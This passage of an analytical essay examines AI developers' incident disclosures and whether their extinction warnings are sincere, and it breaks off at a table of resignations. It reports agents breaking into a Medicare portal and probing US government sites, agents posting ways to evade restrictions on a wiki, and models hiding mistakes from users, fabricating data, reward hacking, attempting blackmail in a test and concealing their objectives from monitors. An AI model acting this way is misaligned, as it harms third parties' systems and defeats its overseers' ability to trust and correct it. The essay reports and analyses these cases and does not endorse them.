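On 19 June, an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurer. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September, using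 an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff dealt with the message almost 36 hours after it was sent.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

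His admission that OpenAI was too slow is credible, since it hurt the company and the government's documents later confirmed the dates. His explanation is harder to accept in full. OpenAI could have told the agency that something had happened and sent the details later. Security was a reason to hurry, because others could still exploit the weakness. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI's staff recorded the breach.

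On the other hand, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. A company determined to hide it would have said nothing. The evidence therefore suggests carelessness, or a low priority for the victim's interests, more than a plan to conceal the breach. Kwon's testimony does not rule out that some people at OpenAI welcomed the delay, during which the company launched its Astra model in early September.

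The victim of a breach may want to keep it quiet as much as the company responsible does, and the Australian government accounts for some of the later delay. About 13 of the 42 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and publication came after the email arrived. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". An official in the responsible minister's office was also asking whether OpenAI planned to go public.

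### The German wiki and the US government sites

OpenAI's silence about DSEwiki, a neglected German-language site for software developers, is harder to defend. The site had received about 20 edits in a decade before AI agents filled it with roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Outside researchers found the posts in late August and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

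Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. The Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, offers some support from outside the company, because researchers observed OpenAI employees repeatedly visiting the wiki after the episode. Security concerns do little to excuse the silence, since the posts were on a public website and a moderator had been deleting them since June.

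Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in that report. That may be true, but it does not explain why OpenAI had published no separate report on the wiki. This incident gives the best grounds of any for suspecting a self-serving delay, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

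The incidents involving American government sites are harder to judge, because the date OpenAI discovered them is not public. On 25 September the company said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents reposted public information from the SEC elsewhere on the internet without being told to. In another, agents found "developer keys" for government data at the Department of Education, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The SEC said the agents had obtained no non-public information. The same day Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site.

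Transluce had taken some of its evidence to OpenAI, so OpenAI may have published because it expected Transluce to. It may equally have been about to publish anyway, and it did warn the agencies. Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks only after outsiders had exposed them. This is true of the Hugging Face and wiki attacks, but in the Medicare case OpenAI alerted a victim that hadn't noticed the attack. Koch also quotes Altman as saying of OpenAI's disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

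### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic took much less time to publish once it knew its models had breached three organizations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped its hacking tests on 23 July when it found suspicious transcripts, identified all three breaches the next day, notified the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The short interval is consistent with a genuine effort to investigate and to warn the victims first.

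Anthropic could probably have kept the breaches quiet for longer, because the victims had not noticed them either. Its account also included unflattering facts. In one case, a model kept attacking a company after concluding that the target was probably real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, report that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review its logs. A fuller review might have revealed the first breach months earlier.

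Anthropic still described the incidents favourably. It called them closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend, because testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. That argument is reasonable for two of the three breaches but weaker for the third, in which the model continued after recognising that its target was real. Being candid was also easier for Anthropic than it would have been a month earlier, because its main rival had just admitted to something worse.

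### What companies routinely withhold

The Hugging Face attack was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Without the attack, the public would probably not know that the model existed.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine how companies use models for sensitive internal work, such as writing code, running safety tests and producing training data for later models. They note that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a model has been used. Neither rule specifies which facts about internal use should become public.

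Their proposal therefore also serves as a list of what outsiders usually cannot find out. It covers the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and the company's internal rules. For example, a developer would report how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool the software that monitors it. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

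Developers already volunteer some of what they know about their models. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published benchmark results, reported a large jump in the model's hacking ability, and said that staff using a preview version had become four times as productive on average. Such announcements can also serve a company's interests, so they don't show that it would be as open about a model that kept evading its monitors.

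Besides the usual reasons for secrecy, Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosure might prompt rivals to speed up their own work, and that a badly behaved model could use details of the safeguards to get past them. They propose giving the public summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that a company would still worry about its reputation if outsiders found its practices alarming. That worry is the most likely cause of understatement, since a customer or regulator would want to know if nobody checked a model's changes to the company's code.

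Companies usually keep training methods even more private. OpenAI made a rare exception in its report on Hugging Face, where it admitted that training may have encouraged the bad behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and some earned rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for completing the task. OpenAI could describe this fault without giving rivals useful details of its methods, but it did so only after the attack had prompted questions.

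None of this proves that the unpublished results are alarming. Many may be dull, and some would reassure people.

### Documents from Musk v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over private messages. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The best-known documents from the dispute show private views that differed from public ones, mostly about openness and control of the company. They contain much less about how dangerous anyone thought a particular model was.

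In December 2015 OpenAI launched with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish their work. Less than a month later Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI itself released the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed.

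Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open partly for safety reasons, because he thought open research might help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system. Recruits and donors heard a commitment to openness that OpenAI's leaders privately expected to relax, and the leaders had not spelled out this reason. They understated a concern, though it was about a hypothetical future system and not one that OpenAI had built.

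When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, the directors had far more evidence than they shared with the public. They announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's case, Sutskever confirmed that he had given independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also said that he had taken much of his material from another executive, so the memo's length does not show that it was accurate. The memo was about Altman's dealings with colleagues, so it affects how far to trust the company but provides little information about its models.

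These papers do not show OpenAI's leaders privately calling a model dangerous while telling the public it was safe, but that is only weak evidence that it never happened. The case concerns the company's structure and its promises to donors, so the lawyers had little reason to search for failed safety tests, and many of the emails date from years before ChatGPT.

### Findings that embarrassed the developers

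Developers also publish unflattering results that outsiders had not found. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model learned from invented emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic's own staff had devised the test, so no outsider could have forced the company to publish the result.

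On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour found during training or evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into notes for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 such notes. During training, many copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users. In a third case, a model searching for earnings figures in a Californian county used someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. These reports make OpenAI's models look bad, so publishing them is decent evidence of some willingness to publish bad news.

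The circumstances weaken that evidence a little. On 5 September, OpenAI had acknowledged its silence about the wiki and promised new disclosure rules. It also conceded that its earlier disclosures had been less frequent than ideal, and it left out the Medicare breach, which its staff had recorded more than a month before. That omission may have been justified, since Services Australia was still confirming what had happened. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary".

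The new rules let outsiders measure future delays. OpenAI says it will publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If the 12-day limit had been counted from 12 August for the Medicare breach, the public would have heard by 28 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the company decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs, so it could meet the deadlines and still take a long time to tell the public.

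Together with the incidents, the six reports suggest that OpenAI was more willing to disclose strange behaviour inside its own systems than harm to other people's systems. Anthropic's quick announcement in July shows that this is not true of every developer. It also shows that a company can investigate and warn victims within days, which makes it harder to explain why OpenAI took 29 days to send an email.

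### The ExxonMobil comparison

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare them with oil companies that understood climate change long before they admitted it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes measured how much ExxonMobil had known. They extracted the temperature forecasts from 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that the company's researchers wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014, then compared them with the warming that followed.

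Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the company's forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the forecasts of independent scientists. The company's models averaged between 67% and 75% on a "skill score", on which a perfect forecast gets 100% and a forecast no better than assuming no change gets zero.

A company's accurate forecasts show that it understated a risk only if it told the public something milder. In 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of the internal ExxonMobil documents they examined accepted that climate change was real and caused by people, while 81% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* expressed doubt. ExxonMobil disputes that it misled the public, and some of its scientists' forecasts had appeared in journals that anyone could read.

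The comparison with AI fails in three ways. Temperature measurements eventually showed whether the climate forecasts were right, but no one can yet test an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Independent climate scientists could make the same forecasts from public data, while outsiders cannot run tests on a model a company has never released. ExxonMobil's advertisements played down the main danger of its product, whereas the heads of AI companies talk about extinction in public.

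OpenAI took weeks to disclose incidents, while ExxonMobil's internal research was not widely known until journalists reported on it in 2015, decades after much of the work. The most revealing AI documents may likewise still be in company files. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its internal documents. If those files contain dated risk estimates, researchers could compare them with the company's public statements from the same weeks, much as Supran and Oreskes did for ExxonMobil.

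## Do AI companies gain by exaggerating the danger?

Some critics think the heads of AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to bring in rules that burden smaller rivals. But a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes, so evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI benefits from alarm does not by itself show that either is exaggerating.

### Fear as advertising

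In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and turns them into threats. He was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, who can inflate a technology's reputation without meaning to help its sellers. The idea also applies to companies' own warnings, since a chief executive who says that his model could break into any bank is also telling customers how capable it is.

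Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is an obvious example of a warning that could also help the company commercially. Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of humans losing control. As evidence of the trend, it said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so the same figures would work well in an advertisement. That week Anthropic also announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share sale, and Fortune (2026) remarked on the timing.

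Others have made the accusation more directly. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 "reads as a positioning statement". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September. She added that the warnings might partly be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI neared their stock market listings, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* in Dagens PS.

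Anthropic acknowledges that its reputation for caution is useful. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy the practice. Benefiting from caution is different from benefiting from exaggeration, but the two are hard to separate in practice because a company's caution looks more impressive if the danger seems terrifying.

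### Fear as lobbying

The other accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. A month later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator who was alarmed by the report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the aim was to use regulation to eliminate open models, which anyone can download and run.

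Amodei answered the charge about start-ups in a public statement that October. He said they were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers Sacks well but LeCun less well. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, earns far more than the threshold, and a company that gives its models away cannot monitor or withdraw them afterwards, so safety rules may burden it more than Anthropic. The accusers also had interests of their own, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open models.

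These explanations lead to different expectations about what a company will do.

| Explanation | What the company would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Accept real losses to reduce the danger, and tell investors and lawmakers what it tells the public | Refusing every cost that rivals do not share, or lobbying against limits on itself |
| Marketing | Stress dangers that imply power, keep quiet about shoddy work, and warn most when raising money | Warnings that put off investors or customers |
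| Regulatory advantage | Ask for rules that cost rivals more than they cost the company | Asking for rules that bind the company hardest |

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the most prominent warning of the year, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misbehaving group of agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

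Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to only the first of these steps. Amodei said explicitly that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

The essay can be read as marketing. Its main example was a rival's accident, which makes Anthropic look better by comparison, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. But Amodei also wrote that similar, milder incidents had happened at his own company, and he told every developer to act as if the attack had been its own. Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Altman and Musk endorsed the essay. Anthropic had not yet listed, but if its chief executive wrote the essay to excite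 investors, it initially had the opposite effect, helping to depress the market in which the company was about to sell.

Anthropic's warnings evidently did not ruin its stock offering. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion in November, including private placements, at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at that price. They kept far more; Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion. Nobody can say whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, because investors were also weighing revenue that had grown about fourteenfold in a year.

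The pursuit of regulatory advantage can also explain Amodei's essay. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down, but a company that was falling behind could use the slowdown to catch up, and Anthropic did struggle against OpenAI that quarter. Because this explanation fits whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, the company's call for a slowdown does little to support it.

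According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed restrictions on sending advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Both policies would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They also follow from his stated fear that an authoritarian government will build powerful AI first, so they are equally consistent with sincere concern and with seeking a regulatory advantage.

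The other chief executives responded within days. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

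The endorsements count a little against the idea that Amodei was attacking his competitors, since rivals would be foolish to endorse a scheme they thought was designed to cripple them. They are even weaker evidence of concern, because they committed nobody to anything apart from the promise about evaluators. Zuckerberg's dissent is just as ambiguous, since a company trying to catch up may dislike a limit on the pace of development for commercial reasons, and may also honestly think it unnecessary.

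### What the pauses cost

Economists call an act a costly signal if an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying it. Stopping work on a valuable model is a plausible example, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. It paused training on its Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. In late September it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Its main rival, Anthropic, had launched Opus 5.5 six days before the decision, so the delay meant Anthropic faced less competition that autumn.

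Companies have gained publicity from withholding a model before. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. Some researchers called this a stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November. But GPT-2 was not a commercial product, so holding it back cost little. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a more expensive way to get attention because it meant giving up sales to paying customers.

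The decision is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI thought the model was unsafe to release. It is much weaker evidence about what its leaders think of the risk of extinction, because a chief executive who had never worried about that risk might have made the same choice for commercial or legal reasons. A model that does badly in safety tests may also be a bad product, and Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company over Hugging Face.

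The same caution applies to OpenAI's share sale. The company filed confidentially in June, and by the end of September Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. By November, however, OpenAI was reportedly considering a listing in 2027. Postponing a listing is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up, and could have ordinary financial causes, such as the fall in technology shares that autumn.

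Anthropic's record is more mixed. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The usual argument for this is that a careful company that pauses alone gives the lead to careless ones. That argument may be correct, and a deeply worried company could accept it, but an unworried company would also want to believe it, so the change is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere. It does show that the earlier promise was unreliable once keeping it might have become expensive.

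Anthropic says it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, it released Opus 5.5. Anthropic said the call to slow down was mostly about future models that could fully automate AI research, and that such models might soon be possible. This is consistent with the essay's statement that pacing does not mean halting progress, but it fits less well with the essay's central sentence, which called for slower improvement in capabilities without an exception for the next product.

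*AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), summarises two further measures that Amodei announced at the end of November. Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future ones. The law he proposed would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

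The 14-day wait is a weak signal because Anthropic gives up little by waiting. It can keep doing research with its older models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how small the offer was. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and the level he fears. The waits would then total 84 days. Amodei called the measure an experiment and a "first small step".

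The six-week delay is more persuasive. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, so a late model costs it money. Outsiders would still need to know whether the training run had been ready to start in November, since a company could present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked the company's caution or concluded that the measures were too small to matter.

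Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check at least one case. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by telling agencies to stop using Claude and labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Nolan recounts. In August a federal district court called the government's actions retaliatory, but in September an appeals panel upheld the label. The case shows that Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer over a principle about what governments may do with AI, but it is little evidence of whether the company exaggerates the chance of extinction.

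### The draft federal bill

Lobbying is a useful check on companies' public warnings because they often do it in private, where they have less reason to perform for the public. In autumn 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law on AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and is worried about AI, gave a hostile but detailed account of it.

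Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would give no special weight to the regulator's view. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly meet the test, since the danger must be "present or impending".

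The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. That would have removed the core of the California law that Anthropic had supported and cited in its defence against Sacks. Another clause was meant to take away states' power to halt a dangerous model, but a drafting gap left it without effect.

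This is hard to reconcile with the essay in which Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Someone who thought a rival might soon do it recklessly would presumably want an effective way to stop it. The draft does not fit Sacks's accusation either, because a company that wanted to burden small competitors with paperwork would be unlikely to abolish the states' paperwork requirements. The draft more probably reflects a large business's ordinary wish for one predictable set of rules and a regulator with limited powers.

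Wiblin partly accepts a more sympathetic explanation: the Trump administration had spent the year in conflict with Anthropic, and officials might have used a broad power to stop training against the company. That risk would justify strict conditions on the federal government, but not taking power away from the states as well. Wiblin suggests that the draft could have let state attorneys general go to the same court. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the bill at length. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but blamed communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state law, though apparently the new version would still not let states halt a model themselves.

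Amodei's public proposals in November were tougher. They included compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and the legal limit on how fast companies could use new models to build newer ones. If that limit applied to the same models as Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would restrict only companies whose models advanced the frontier, and so would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. This counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to gain a regulatory advantage. But Amodei published the proposals after the criticism of the draft, and a public proposal is easier to make than a private instruction to lobbyists.

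### What Anthropic told investors

A commentary published on The State of AI, a little-known website, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". Anthropic would soon have to state its views in its S-1, which became public on 26 October. OpenAI's filing remains confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

An S-1 goes through a vetting process that has no equivalent for an essay on a chief executive's website. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who sue over a misleading S-1 do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors can sue even over a sentence that begins "we believe" if the company did not hold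 that belief.

However, investors sue when they lose money because of something a company failed to mention, and hardly ever because its filing was too gloomy. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Liability therefore makes a filing a good test of whether a company has concealed a danger to shareholders, but not of whether it has exaggerated one. Because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, liability also has almost no force for that risk.

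Even so, Anthropic's wording is informative. The company attributed the warning about existential risk to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. Nolan reports that it acknowledged the concern also exists "within our organization". The warning's main sentence gives no probability, but Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade. Hubinger also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

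If executives thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, they would have used their most vivid version here. They used a milder one, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain the mildness, since the law punishes omissions. More likely, the lawyers and bankers expected a blunter warning to put buyers off. This is some of the best evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing, at least those aimed at investors.

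The filing still used AI's risks to promote the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, observes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter to shareholders presented the company as created to help the world avoid AI's dangers. To accept that message, investors must believe that AI is dangerous in general and that Anthropic is the right company to handle it. A specific admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence would have undermined the second belief.

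Other passages are less flattering and more specific. Anthropic wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that their misbehaviour could undermine that work. It also said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". A company that wanted only to advertise its models' power would have little reason to cast doubt on its own measurements. These statements also describe present weaknesses that evaluators could check.

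Investors learned more than readers of the September essay did about the competitive pressure on Anthropic to pursue recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making this process, also called "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The public had heard that the process must go ahead carefully, if at all. Both statements could be sincere, but together they imply that the company believes it must pursue the thing it is warning about to stay competitive.

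The widely reported length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of the danger to the public, because the law requires disclosure of risks to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues for a second prospectus covering AI's risks to everyone else.

### People with less to gain

Some people without a commercial interest in the warnings are more alarmed than the companies, which would be surprising if that interest were inflating the warnings. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, said that Anthropic was right to issue its June warning but had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, examined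 the employees' open letter on pacing. They thought the uncertainty was substantial but took the claims seriously enough to recommend that the government start preparing.

Surveys are better evidence than the views of a few think-tank authors. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the main question was 5%. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is therefore higher than most researchers' estimates, but many people who do not run AI companies also put the risk at 10% or more.

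That survey is limited evidence here because its headline figures combine academics with industry researchers, only about 15% of those invited replied, and they answered in 2023, before most of the capabilities that now worry people existed. The Pew Research Center did separate the two groups in a 2025 survey of American AI experts. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. One would expect the opposite if commercial interest made people sound alarmed. However, trust in companies is not the same as a belief that AI is safe, and most industry experts do not work for a frontier developer.

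The lowest estimates come from people chosen for their forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in AI risk gave 3%. The superforecasters had little to gain either way, so their lower estimate supports the suspicion that people close to the subject overestimate the danger. But having no stake in a question doesn't guarantee accuracy. The superforecasters also gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against 8.6% from the specialists, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

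Companies also attract people who already hold certain views. Suppose 1,000 researchers are looking for work, and 100 of them think AI will soon be both very powerful and very dangerous. Larkfield, the invented developer, appeals to such people, so it hires half of them and a tenth of the other 900. It employs 50 worried researchers and 90 others, so about 36% of its staff hold a view that only 10% of the original 1,000 held, although nobody has changed their mind or seen secret evidence.

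Anthropic must attract people who already worry about AI, since its founders left OpenAI over safety and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that many recruits came because of its responsible practices. Amodei himself worked on AI risk as early as 2016, years before he had a company to promote. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but it also means that his concern did not originate in anything he has seen at Anthropic. Because of this selection, agreement among hundreds of employees that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent witnesses.

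Selection can also work the other way. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and some employees who become certain leave. Those who stay are likely to think that AI will be extremely powerful and that their company has a reasonable chance of controlling it. Surveys of current staff could therefore overstate how powerful AI will become and understate how dangerous it is. Asking each employee for an estimate when she joins and again two years later would be more informative, because the change would reflect what she had learned inside, though it might also reflect her colleagues' opinions.

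## What do resignations and testimony add to a warning?

A chief executive who warns about AI normally keeps his job and his shares, so people can suspect that he profits from the warning. An insider who resigns over the same danger loses at least a salary, so many listeners believe her more readily. They have good reason to think she is sincere, but they can learn almost nothing from her resignation about whether she is right.

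### What a sacrifice can prove

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If less able people find a degree too hard to be worth the trouble, having one is evidence of ability. A resignation can signal sincerity in the same way. It is good evidence when the person resigning gives up more than an insincere person could hope to gain from it, but less than speaking out is worth to a sincere one.

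Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, holds shares worth $3 million that will vest in two months. She resigns today, giving up the shares, and warns that the company's next model is dangerous. A colleague with the same shares who did not believe the warning but wanted to be famous might expect to earn $500,000 from speeches and a book. He would lose a net $2.5 million by copying her, and he could give the same speeches after his shares vested. Her resignation is therefore good evidence that she believes the warning and thinks it urgent. It would be much weaker evidence if the shares were worth $100,000, or if she already had $50 million.

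None of this shows that the model is dangerous. If a fault in Larkfield's testing software had counted every failure twice, she would be just as frightened and would give up the same $3 million. At most, the prospect of losing that much money gives people a reason to check their evidence first. The loss can also make them reluctant to change their minds afterwards, because they would have to accept that they gave up the money over a mistake.

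### Six resignations

The table compares six people who left frontier developers with a public warning or complaint.

| Who left, and when | What they gave up | What new fact they disclosed | What they left out, and the likely reason |
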